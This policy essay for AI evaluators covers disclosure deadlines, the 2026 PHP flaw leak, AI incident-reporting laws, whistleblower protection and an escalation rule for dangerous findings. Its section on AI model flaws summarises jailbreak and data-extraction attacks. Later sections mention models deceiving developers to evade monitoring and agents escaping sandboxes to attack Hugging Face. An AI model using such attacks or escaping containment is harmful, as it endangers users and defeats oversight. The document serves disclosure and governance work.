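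Project Zero later made two changes that are useful for AI evaluators. Since 2021, when a vendor patches a flaw before the deadline, it has waited another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the patch. In July 2025, it began a trial of publicly naming the affected product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. Customers can then ask the vendor about the flaw, while attackers learn very little.

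### Evidence that disclosure speeds repairs

Deadlines make sense only if the prospect of publicity makes vendors work faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested part of this assumption with records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They compared how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public, allowing for factors such as the flaw's severity.

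Disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor has a 2% chance each day of patching an undisclosed flaw, the average wait is 50 days. If disclosure raises that chance to 5%, the average wait falls to 20 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

The severity-adjusted estimate is better evidence than a simple plot of the data. Shape of Code (2016) plots the share of flaws still unpatched over time, and its survival curve seems to contradict the popular belief that publicity hurries vendors. But a plot like this doesn't adjust for severity. If finders report the worst flaws privately, and vendors hurry to fix those, privately reported flaws will appear to be patched faster even if publicity helps. The adjusted estimate does depend on having measured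 severity well.

The study has other limits. Its data come from the early 2000s, before automatic updates and bug bounties were common. It also measures what happens after publication, while a deadline is supposed to work mainly through the threat of publication. Project Zero's figures bear more directly on whether that threat works. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Other improvements in vendors' security work may explain some of that fall.

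A deadline can speed up patches and still be too short. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model a planner who sets the deadline in the public interest and a vendor who decides when to patch. In the model, the vendor usually patches later than is best for society because its customers bear much of the harm. The planner therefore sets an earlier deadline to hurry the vendor, but if it is too early, attackers learn of the flaw before a patch exists.

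### Comparing three deadlines

A simple example shows how this works. Suppose attackers independently rediscover a secret flaw with a fixed chance each day, and always use it once they do. If the finder publishes before there is a patch, attackers who didn't already know have a 60% chance of using the flaw before the patch arrives. Suppose also that vendors respond to each policy as follows:

- With a 45-day deadline, they patch 75% of flaws on day 30 and miss the deadline for the rest.
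- With a 90-day deadline, they patch 95% on day 50 and miss it for the rest.
- With no deadline, they patch everything on day 180, and nobody publishes before then.

The table gives the share of flaws that attackers use before a patch exists.

| Policy | Rediscovery at 0.05% a day | Rediscovery at 0.5% a day | Rediscovery at 1% a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 days | 16% | 27% | 38% |
| 90 days | 5% | 25% | 42% |
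| No deadline | 9% | 59% | 84% |

The lowest rate amounts to about 17% a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated in 2017 that people independently rediscovered 15% to 20% of flaws within a year, while a RAND study that year put the figure at 5.7% for a collection of secret exploits. At rates like these, the 90-day policy does best, and the 45-day policy does worst because too many flaws become public before vendors have fixed them.

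At ten times that rate, the two deadlines are nearly equal, and at twenty times, the shorter one is slightly better. Having no deadline becomes very dangerous. These results depend heavily on how vendors behave. If vendors patched everything by day 60 without pressure, having no deadline would expose only 3% of flaws at the lowest rate and would beat both deadlines. An evaluator therefore has less need to threaten a vendor that reliably patches quickly, but it usually can't know in advance which vendors will.

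### Cisco, the Boston subway and Volkswagen

Vendors have sometimes gone to court instead of negotiating a date. In July 2005, Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), was due to show the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas how an attacker could take over Cisco's routers, which carried much of the internet's traffic. Cisco had released a patch in April for the flaw he used. Lynn feared that customers didn't realise how urgently they needed the update, and that people who had stolen Cisco's source code were working on similar attacks. Cisco feared the talk would help those people and expose its trade secrets.

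ISS withdrew its support for the talk, and Cisco had Lynn's slides torn out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. Cisco and ISS sued him and the conference that day. Within a day he settled and agreed not to discuss the material again, but copies of the slides were already spreading online. No router attack followed on the scale he had warned of.

Lynn's timing satisfies the rule, since the patch had been available to customers for about three months. His duty of confidentiality to his employer was a separate problem, and an evaluator should address such duties in its contract.

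The Boston case is less favourable to the researchers. In August 2008 three MIT students, Zack Anderson, R.J. Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, planned to describe weaknesses in the city's subway tickets at the DEF CON conference. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) met them only days before the talk. It feared widespread fare-dodging and asked a court to silence them for five months while it worked on the problem. The students feared losing the right to present their research and said they had always meant to leave out the details someone would need to ride for free.

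A judge blocked the talk the day before it was due. But the conference had already handed out the slides, and the MBTA had attached the students' more detailed confidential report to its public court filing. Ten days later another judge let the order lapse because giving a talk probably didn't violate the hacking law the agency had relied on. The agency later dropped the case, and the students agreed to help it improve the system.

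The students won, but a few days' notice was far too short for a fare system. If they had reported the flaws in May and said they would publish in August, the MBTA would have had a much weaker case for an emergency order.

Volkswagen's dispute involved a flaw that was very hard to fix. Flavio Garcia, Roel Verdult and Baris Ege had broken Megamos Crypto, a chip-based system that stops a car from starting without its own key. They told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012, nine months before they planned to publish. Volkswagen feared that thieves would use the paper to steal millions of cars, including Porsches and Bentleys. The researchers worried that secrecy would leave owners trusting an insecure system, and pointed out that they had worked from software already on sale online.

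In June 2013 England's High Court temporarily banned publication of the paper's key details. The researchers had refused to publish without the algorithm. After long negotiations, the paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

Nine months was generous notice, but an ordinary patch was impossible on any deadline because the chips were in cars and keys that people already owned. The two-year delay gave car makers some time to change new models, though existing owners learned nothing that would help them protect their cars. A redaction procedure like the one for evaluation reports would have started with identifying the sentence that mattered.

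### Flaws in AI models

Some flaws in AI systems are ordinary software flaws, such as a security hole in a developer's login page. These need a patch, and coordinated disclosure works as usual. Flaws in the models themselves are harder to fix, for several reasons.

In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that telling ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it output text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They also warned that blocking this prompt would be easier than stopping the model from memorising data. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it has fixed the attack even though the model still memorises data.

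Many fixes to a model only reduce how often something goes wrong. Suppose a jailbreak works in 2% of attempts and the developer promises to get it below 0.1%. The evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes to be 95% confident that the developer had met that target. The two sides should agree on the target rate and the retest when they agree on the publication date, or they will probably argue just before publication about whether the flaw is fixed.

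A jailbreak may work on several developers' models. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues described strings of characters, found by attacking open models, that often worked on closed ones too. One version of the attack succeeded 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers told the companies before publishing. An evaluator who tests only one model won't know which others are affected, and the first developer to release a fix may reveal the method to people attacking the other models.

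Released weights, the files that contain a model, create the same difficulty as Volkswagen's chips. The developer can publish a better version, but anyone who downloaded the old one can keep using it. A long delay before publishing the flaw won't change this, but a short one gives companies that host the model time to add filters.

The following starting points take these differences into account. They are suggestions, since the field has no agreed standard.

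| Flaw | Whom to tell | What counts as a fix | First deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A way into the developer's servers | The developer | A patch that stops the attack | 90 days, or 7 if attackers are using it |
| A jailbreak of one hosted model | The developer, which tells companies that build on it | A success rate below the agreed target | 45 days |
| A jailbreak of several developers' models | Every affected developer, on the same day | Each developer's own retest | 90 days, with one date for all |
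| Harmful behaviour with no known fix | The developer | A lower rate, a limit on use or a clear warning | 90 days |
| A flaw in released weights | The developer and the main hosts | A new version, and filters at the hosts | 30 days |

The deadline can be shorter for a hosted model than for installed software because the developer can change the model or its filters without waiting for users to install an update. Retraining takes longer, but the developer can often block the known method of exploiting the flaw first. When the deadline arrives, the evaluator should at least publish that the flaw exists, how serious it is and what users can do. The evaluator can decide separately whether to include the working prompt.

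### Flaw reports and who passes them on

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard flaw report that covers harmful behaviour as well as security problems. The report records which system and version the finder tested, how to reproduce the flaw, which policy the output violates, how often the flaw occurs and who could be harmed. Developers can then sort reports quickly and check whether their own models have flaws found in other developers' models.

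A flaw report needs more than the model's version number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that what a frontier model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the systems around it. If a report leaves out the system prompt, other people may be unable to reproduce the flaw.

The paper's other main proposals are broad disclosure programmes at each developer, with safe harbours for researchers, and a shared centre that would send each report to everyone affected. The centre would save a small evaluator from having to find contacts at ten companies. But it would also be a tempting target for attackers, because it would hold working attacks on all those companies' systems. It should therefore store the prompts separately from the descriptions and delete the prompts when they are no longer needed.

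Someone also has to settle disagreements over what counts as a flaw. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI describes, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a related framework that includes an adjudication process. Jonathan Spring of the US cybersecurity agency CISA argued for handling AI vulnerabilities within the existing system for software vulnerabilities. Spring's approach is quicker to set up, but security teams may not know how to handle a report that a chatbot encourages self-harm.

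Parts of the proposal now exist, including HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, which shows that an existing coordinator for software flaws can handle at least some AI flaws. Frontier Model Forum members signed an agreement that year to share vulnerability information with one another, but outside evaluators and the smaller companies that build on these models don't get the same access.

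Paid bounties can restrict publication. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards and required participants to sign an NDA covering their prompts and findings. Keeping the prompts secret is sensible for that subject, but it is much harder to defend hiding whether anyone succeeded. An evaluator should ask for a date after which it can disclose at least the number of successful attacks.

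### The PHP leak and the case for shorter deadlines

In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited the core of PHP and reported its findings without setting a publication deadline. Mihail Kirov, one of the five auditors, recalls in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that the published report left two findings blank until PHP had fixed them. One had a CVE identifier that was still unpublished two years later.

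The auditors had classed the problem as a way to crash a server. While repairing one of the flaws they found, a PHP developer saw signs of a deeper one, but nobody could turn it into a working attack. Every possible fix broke something else, and the security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't choose one. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

Kirov rejects the idea that anyone simply ignored a warning, and considers it defensible that the team dealt first with flaws of proven impact. That seems fair, but a deadline would have forced the team to make its hard choice sooner, and even a notice without details would have let hosting companies ask about it.

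Kirov also found that the audit had come close to the more serious attack. The auditors would have needed to change three characters of their test input, add 923 characters of filler and use a different server setup, which was outside the audit's scope. Their own setup killed the process after the crash, which hid the damage. An evaluator should therefore tell the vendor which setups it didn't test. Otherwise, the vendor may assume the observed harm is the worst possible.

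On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack on PHP, which most websites use, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. On 24 August the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit the flaw. PHP released its fix on 21 October, 71 days after the first reports. A strict 45-day deadline would have passed on 25 September, before the fix was ready, while a 90-day deadline would have lasted until 9 November.

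Details of the PHP flaws leaked before the scheduled patch release. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that the companies involved wanted to keep the flaws quiet until patches were ready because modern AI models can produce working attacks so quickly. On 20 October, a Hacker News user posted the two CVE identifiers and the range of affected versions, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack. PHP then released the patches a day early.

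The software distributor Chainguard had received the patch in advance and released it to its customers early on 21 October, before PHP's announcement. Attackers could then study the fix while almost everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports don't hold up.

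Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) also dates the first attempts to 17 October. These attempts may not have succeeded, however, and the PHP Foundation found no working exploits among those circulating on the evening of the 20th. Even if Lorenc was right about the danger, the better response was to press PHP to release the fix to everyone at once.

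*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that hundreds of websites went offline as a precaution and that defenders largely averted mass attacks. But many servers will stay vulnerable. Greig cites a count of at least 758,000 internet addresses running PHP versions that no longer get updates, and an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive a patch.

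Two teams reported the same flaw on the same day, which suggests that AI has made rediscovery much more common. But this isn't a fair measure of how fast criminals would find the flaw. Calif was auditing PHP through an OpenAI programme, so both teams were examining the same code at the same time, probably with similar tools. Anyone choosing a deadline today should still take the higher rates in the earlier table seriously.

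At those rates, shortening the deadline helps little unless vendors also patch faster. With rediscovery at 0.5% a day, cutting it from 90 days to 45 raises the share of flaws that attackers use first from 25% to 27%. If vendors could patch 95% of flaws on day 20 and the finder published the rest on day 45, the share would fall to about 12%. Evaluators can help by sending a tested patch with the report, and AI companies that find flaws in volunteer-run software can pay people to fix them.

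Publication doesn't guarantee a quick repair either. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another serious PHP flaw became public two days after the October patches, and that PHP was still preparing the fix on 19 November. By then, attackers had been able to read about the flaw for nearly four weeks, and users still had no patch.

Ninety days is still a sensible maximum for flaws that are hard to fix, but it should no longer be the default for every flaw. An evaluator should ask for an earlier date if a second team independently finds the same flaw, and publish within days if attacks begin. It should also limit how many people know about the flaw. If 30 organisations receive a patch early and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 26%. Distributors need some advance notice, but most could receive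 the patch a day or two before release instead of weeks.

The deadline also has to allow for the number of reports. If an evaluator uses AI to find 200 flaws and reports them all at once, each with a 90-day deadline, a team of volunteers can't fix them in time. The evaluator should send the ten worst first and start the 90 days for each of the others when the team begins work on it, with an outer limit of perhaps 180 days so that no flaw waits two years again.

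## When findings must go to a regulator or to people at risk

A private report with a publication deadline is appropriate when a flaw can wait for a fix. But some dangers are too urgent for that, and some developers will deny that there is anything to fix. The law rarely covers what an evaluator should do in these cases, because current statutes place the duty to report on developers and mostly apply only after someone has been harmed. An evaluator that finds the danger earlier usually has to decide on ethical grounds whether to tell a regulator or the people at risk.

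A workable rule is that an evaluator should go to the authorities if it has good evidence that people could be seriously hurt and the developer isn't containing the danger in time. It should also warn the people at risk directly if it knows who they are and they could act on the warning.

### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

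1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The risk must be one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

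The first three require actual harm, and the fourth leaves out much of what an evaluator would see. So if an evaluator finds that a model on public sale gives expert help with a weapon, that is not a reportable incident. The Hugging Face break-in may not count either. Nobody was hurt, so that would depend on whether the agents that escaped their sandboxes were deceiving OpenAI.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories but a shorter deadline. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they know enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March, bring the act closer to California's law and take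 effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice, which providers may sign as a way of complying, sets specific deadlines for these reports.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for the first report | Who must report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Developer |
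| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Developer |
| EU AI Act | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later | Without undue delay | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Developers that sign |
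| FRONTIER Act, July text | A bill | 72 hours | Developer, and in some cases a licensed verifier |

A finding can have legal consequences even when nobody has been hurt. Developers that sign the EU code promise to update the safety report they give the AI Office if they have reason to think their case for accepting a risk no longer holds. California bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that ignores a credible finding and keeps calling its model safe would have trouble relying on that exception.

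Congress could still override the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall because of the override. The FRONTIER Act's July text would also have overridden the state laws, as would a Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

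None of these has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The politics have since shifted, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that none of the three leading federal bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would pre-empt stronger state laws.

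### Whether evaluators have duties of their own

The two state laws and the EU's rules for general-purpose models place all these duties on the developer and don't require an outside evaluator to report anything. Both states let any member of the public, including an evaluator, report an incident, but officials must review only the reports that come from developers and may ignore the rest. In Europe, the Act's panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model before it has caused harm, so an evaluator could take its evidence to the panel.

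General criminal law can still require disclosure. In Britain, for instance, it is an offence to withhold information that one believes could help prevent an act of terrorism, unless one has a reasonable excuse. An evaluator who found a user's plan for such an attack in a chat log would have to tell the police.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the state proposals that became law were modest and resembled existing industry practice. That may help explain why those laws leave evaluators out, since hardly any evaluator had a reporting duty for lawmakers to copy.

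Some federal proposals would create a duty to report. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July FRONTIER Act says the largest developers would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". If a verifier determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then restrict or suspend the model. The Great American AI Act draft could require a verifier to file a supplemental report if new information cast doubt on an earlier favourable finding. That would be useful because an evaluator that revises its conclusion after an engagement may otherwise have nobody to tell.

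The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) should define its trigger for referral more clearly. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this covers a present risk of an attack even if no attack is impending. A verifier might therefore have to refer any released model that could materially help a terrorist, even with no sign that a terrorist was using it. Another verifier might wait for evidence of a plot. Congress should specify which reading it intends, because the two would lead to very different numbers of reports to the Secretary.

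The bill improves on the state laws by dropping the injury requirement. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, points out that three of its four triggers for an incident report require no harm. Losing control of a model would be enough, so the Hugging Face break-in would qualify much more easily. A House bill introduced in June goes further and would make developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). That would cover most of what evaluators find, but the developer would still do the reporting.

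### Whistleblowers and confidentiality agreements

California's SB 53 protects only a narrow group of whistleblowers. A developer may not stop or punish a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. A covered employee is one whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside evaluator does that work for a different employer, so the protection doesn't apply. SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have included contractors and unpaid advisers.

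New York's amending bill has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law covers individual contractors as well as employees. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. A freelance red-teamer might qualify, but the staff of an evaluation company probably wouldn't, at least against the developer. At the federal level, the Great American AI Act draft covers employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 but which hasn't passed, would add independent contractors.

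EU law offers much broader protection. The Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects the organisation a whistleblower works for, and it lists early cancellation of a services contract as a form of retaliation. An evaluator whose employee reported a breach could therefore argue that the developer had no right to end the engagement in response.

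A confidentiality agreement generally can't lawfully stop someone from reporting a suspected crime to the authorities. The Directive's protections can't be waived by contract. In the United States, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids anyone from impeding an individual's reports to the SEC about possible securities violations, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule could cover an evaluator who believes that a developer is misleading investors about safety. A 2016 federal law also protects individuals, including contractors, from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

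These protections mostly depend on a suspected breach of law, but a model can be very dangerous even if no law has been broken. The American ones protect individuals, so it is unclear whether a developer could sue the evaluator's organisation for breach of contract. A judge might refuse to enforce an agreement that hid a serious danger, but a small nonprofit would be unwise to rely on that. A contract signed today could still be as restrictive as METR's were in 2023.

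One sentence would close most of the gap:

*Nothing in this agreement prevents either party or its staff from giving information to a public authority, or from warning a person in danger, if they reasonably believe this could help prevent serious harm.*

A developer that objects to this sentence is asking the evaluator to stay silent about serious harm, and the evaluator should refuse the engagement.

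### Auditors and illegal acts

Accountants have had a reporting duty since 1995, when Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. It applies to auditors of listed companies and works in steps:

1. An auditor that learns of a possible illegal act must work out whether it is likely to have happened. If so, the auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
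2. The auditor reports its conclusions to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, the company hasn't dealt with it properly, and the auditor expects to have to change its report or resign as a result.
3. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send the SEC its own report. Resigning doesn't remove this duty.

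If the auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the SEC should hear from the company by Tuesday or from the auditor by Wednesday. Private parties cannot sue an auditor over what it states in such a report.

Much of this would work well for AI. The company gets a chance to report itself, the auditor doesn't have to take the company's word that it has done so, and the company gains nothing by dismissing the auditor at the last minute. The protection from lawsuits matters even more for an AI evaluator, which may have a hundredth of the developer's money.

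Under Section 10A, an auditor considers whether an act was illegal and how it affects the accounts. That trigger fits AI evaluation badly, because no law prohibits a model from being good at virology. The early steps are also too loose, because "as soon as practicable" can last for months. Congress's audit office found that the SEC had received only 29 reports under Section 10A between 1996 and May 2003, or about four a year, in a period that included the Enron and WorldCom frauds. An AI version of the rule needs a deadline for the first step as well as the last.

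### Therapists and people in danger

The other established duty is to potential victims. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

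In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The therapists in the case argued that nobody can predict violence reliably. The court accepted this and required only the skill that other professionals would ordinarily show. It also ruled that confidentiality ends "where the public peril begins".

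The court limited the duty four years later. A county had released a young man who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed one. The court found that the county had no duty to warn the whole neighbourhood, because nobody could have identified the victim beforehand and a general warning would have done little good.

This limit applies to AI models that help people make weapons. The victims could be anyone and can't protect themselves, and a public warning would mainly inform people who want a weapon, so an evaluator who finds such a model should go to an authority. But if an evaluator finds that a hospital's assistant sometimes recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, the people at risk are that hospital's patients, and the hospital could switch the assistant off within the hour. The evaluator should ring the hospital even if the developer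 would rather investigate first. AISI's warning to GitHub in July was similar, since both GitHub and the software project's maintainer could act on it.

*Tarasoff* also rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and an evaluator has no such relationship with the people who use a model. A court might therefore not impose the duty on evaluators, but the reasoning is still a good guide to what they should do.

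### An escalation rule

An evaluator has to weigh the harm a report could prevent against the harm it could cause if the finding is wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the finding is correct, *B* the expected harm prevented if it is, and *C* the harm caused if it isn't. Reporting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose a model's answers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack in the next month, and the attack would kill 1,000 people. Valuing each life at $10 million, the expected harm is $1 million. If a report to the authorities would halve that harm, *B*, the expected harm prevented, is $500,000. If a mistaken confidential report would waste $500,000 worth of people's time, the evaluator should report once it is more than 50% confident in the finding. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000,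 *B* is $5 million and about 9% confidence is enough.

These inputs are guesses, and nobody could estimate them well in the middle of an engagement. The calculation does show that an evaluator shouldn't wait until it is certain, especially if the possible harm is very large. It also suggests a lower standard for a confidential report than for a public alarm, which costs more if it is wrong. For everyday use, the two sides can put something simpler in the contract:

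| Finding | Tell the developer | Tell the board | Tell an authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone may die or be seriously hurt within days | At once | At once | At once, and no later than 24 hours |
| A model in use could contribute to many deaths, and a second expert agrees | The same day | After 24 hours, if managers dispute it or don't reply | After 72 hours, unless a retest shows that the danger is contained |
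| The same danger, but no second expert has confirmed it | The same day | After 72 hours | After 7 days, if the developer has blocked further testing |
| The same danger in an unreleased model | The same day | Within a week | Before release, if the developer plans to go ahead without a fix |
| Serious harm that doesn't threaten life | In the ordinary private report | If the developer misses the deadline | If a law requires it |

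At every level, the evaluator also warns people at risk if it can identify them and they can do something about the danger. The time limit starts when the evaluator first tells the developer about the finding, and a promise to fix the problem doesn't stop it. Without the rule on blocked testing, a developer could keep the evaluator's confidence low by denying it what it needs to check the finding.

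The rule gives sensible answers in some recent cases. METR's November finding about Anthropic's early warning threshold would have required only an ordinary report, since METR judged the catastrophic risk to be low. The maintainer in AISI's test would have received a warning immediately.

The table does less well with OpenAI's July incident. Models were already reaching the internet from their sandbox in late May. Because nobody's life was in danger then, an embedded evaluator following the table would have put this in an ordinary report, although intervening at that point could have prevented the incident. The table needs another line for agents that escape containment. It should require evaluators to report the first escape to the board that day and a second to an authority within 72 hours, even if neither did any damage. Someone outside OpenAI might then have known about the escapes before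 the attack on Hugging Face began.

### A disputed finding in March 2027

Larkspur, the developer in the specimen authorization, has been selling its model to the public since January. Redfern's authorization lets it test a copy of the model but not the public app.

- **Tuesday 9 March, 2 p.m.** In 6 of 40 attempts, a Redfern tester gets the model to correct mistakes in a procedure for making a biological weapon. The true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 30%. Redfern stops, because more dangerous text wouldn't make the finding much clearer, and locks away the transcripts.
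- **Tuesday, 5 p.m.** Redfern phones Larkspur's two contacts and describes the problem. This starts the 72 hours.
- **Wednesday 10 March.** A second biologist, who doesn't know what the first one concluded, finds that the answers go beyond public sources. Redfern is now about 70% confident that they would help someone with basic training.
- **Thursday 11 March.** Larkspur replies that all of this is in textbooks, and that the public app's filters would block it anyway. Redfern asks for the textbook references and for permission to make 300 attempts on the app. It also writes to the independent director named in its contract.
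- **Friday 12 March, 5 p.m.** Larkspur has sent no references and refused the test. The director hasn't replied. Redfern reports to the authorities.

Redfern has no legal duty to report the finding. Nobody has come to harm, so state law doesn't require Larkspur to report it either. Redfern's contract should contain the sentence on public authorities. If it doesn't, Redfern should check what Larkspur has published about the model's risks. A misleading statement might break California's law, and most legal protection would cover Redfern's staff only if they suspected a violation. Redfern should talk to a lawyer before Friday.

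No American regulator is clearly responsible for receiving Redfern's report. CAISI understands the subject but can't order Larkspur to do anything, and California's emergency office doesn't have to read the report. The government's new assessment scheme doesn't help much. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the scheme is voluntary, concentrates on cyber capabilities and gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its first release to trusted partners. Redfern should send its report to CAISI and the state office, and also to the EU's AI Office if Larkspur sells the model in Europe. Of the three, only the AI Office is part of a body that can order a developer to restrict a model.

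The report should fit on a page. It gives the model version, the number of attempts and the two biologists' conclusions, and it states that Redfern hasn't tested the public app. It includes Larkspur's objections in Larkspur's own words. It leaves out the dangerous answers, which Redfern can show an official in person.

Two replies from Larkspur would have made the urgent report unnecessary. If the textbook references had checked out, Redfern would have become much less confident, and it should have recorded the disagreement in its ordinary report. If 300 attempts on the app had all failed, Redfern could have been 95% confident that the filters let through less than about 1% of such requests. It could then have cancelled the urgent report, but it should still have included the finding in the final one. But if Larkspur's logs had shown a customer asking the same questions, Redfern should have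 called the police on Tuesday.

The authorities may well decide that Larkspur was right. If Redfern's 70% estimate is accurate, about three in ten such reports will turn out to be mistaken. If none were ever mistaken, that would mean Redfern was waiting too long to report.

### Lost access, too many reports and false alarms

The most serious objection to mandatory reporting is that developers will show evaluators less. One of the dissenting judges in *Tarasoff* similarly argued that patients would confide less in therapists, and there is some evidence for this concern. Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted mandatory duties to warn at different times, and estimated in 2014 that these laws raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is only one study, though, and many other things affect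 homicide rates.

Most outside evaluation is voluntary, so developers can avoid evaluators much more easily than patients can avoid therapists. A strict reporting duty on evaluators alone would therefore be a mistake today. It would be better to put a right to report in every contract now and add a narrow legal duty once the law also requires developers to admit evaluators. The July FRONTIER Act combines the legal duty with required access. The largest developers it covers would have to give a verifier access to unredacted materials at any time. They could still be slow and unhelpful, but they couldn't refuse access.

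Regulators could also receive more reports than they can read. American banks filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year. Banks face penalties for missing a suspicious transaction and hardly any for reporting an innocent one, so they report a great deal. Auditors file almost no reports under Section 10A, which requires them to make a difficult judgment about their own client first.

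An AI reporting duty could fall between the two if it required a second opinion. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 serious tests a year and ten uncover a real danger. If evaluators report 90% of the real dangers and 5% of the other tests, officials receive about 58 reports, of which 9 are correct. If a second expert then confirms 90% of the correct reports and 10% of the wrong ones, officials receive about 13 reports, of which 8 are correct, but the second review loses or delays one real danger. A small office can investigate 13 reports properly. The gain would be smaller if both experts had the same blind spots.

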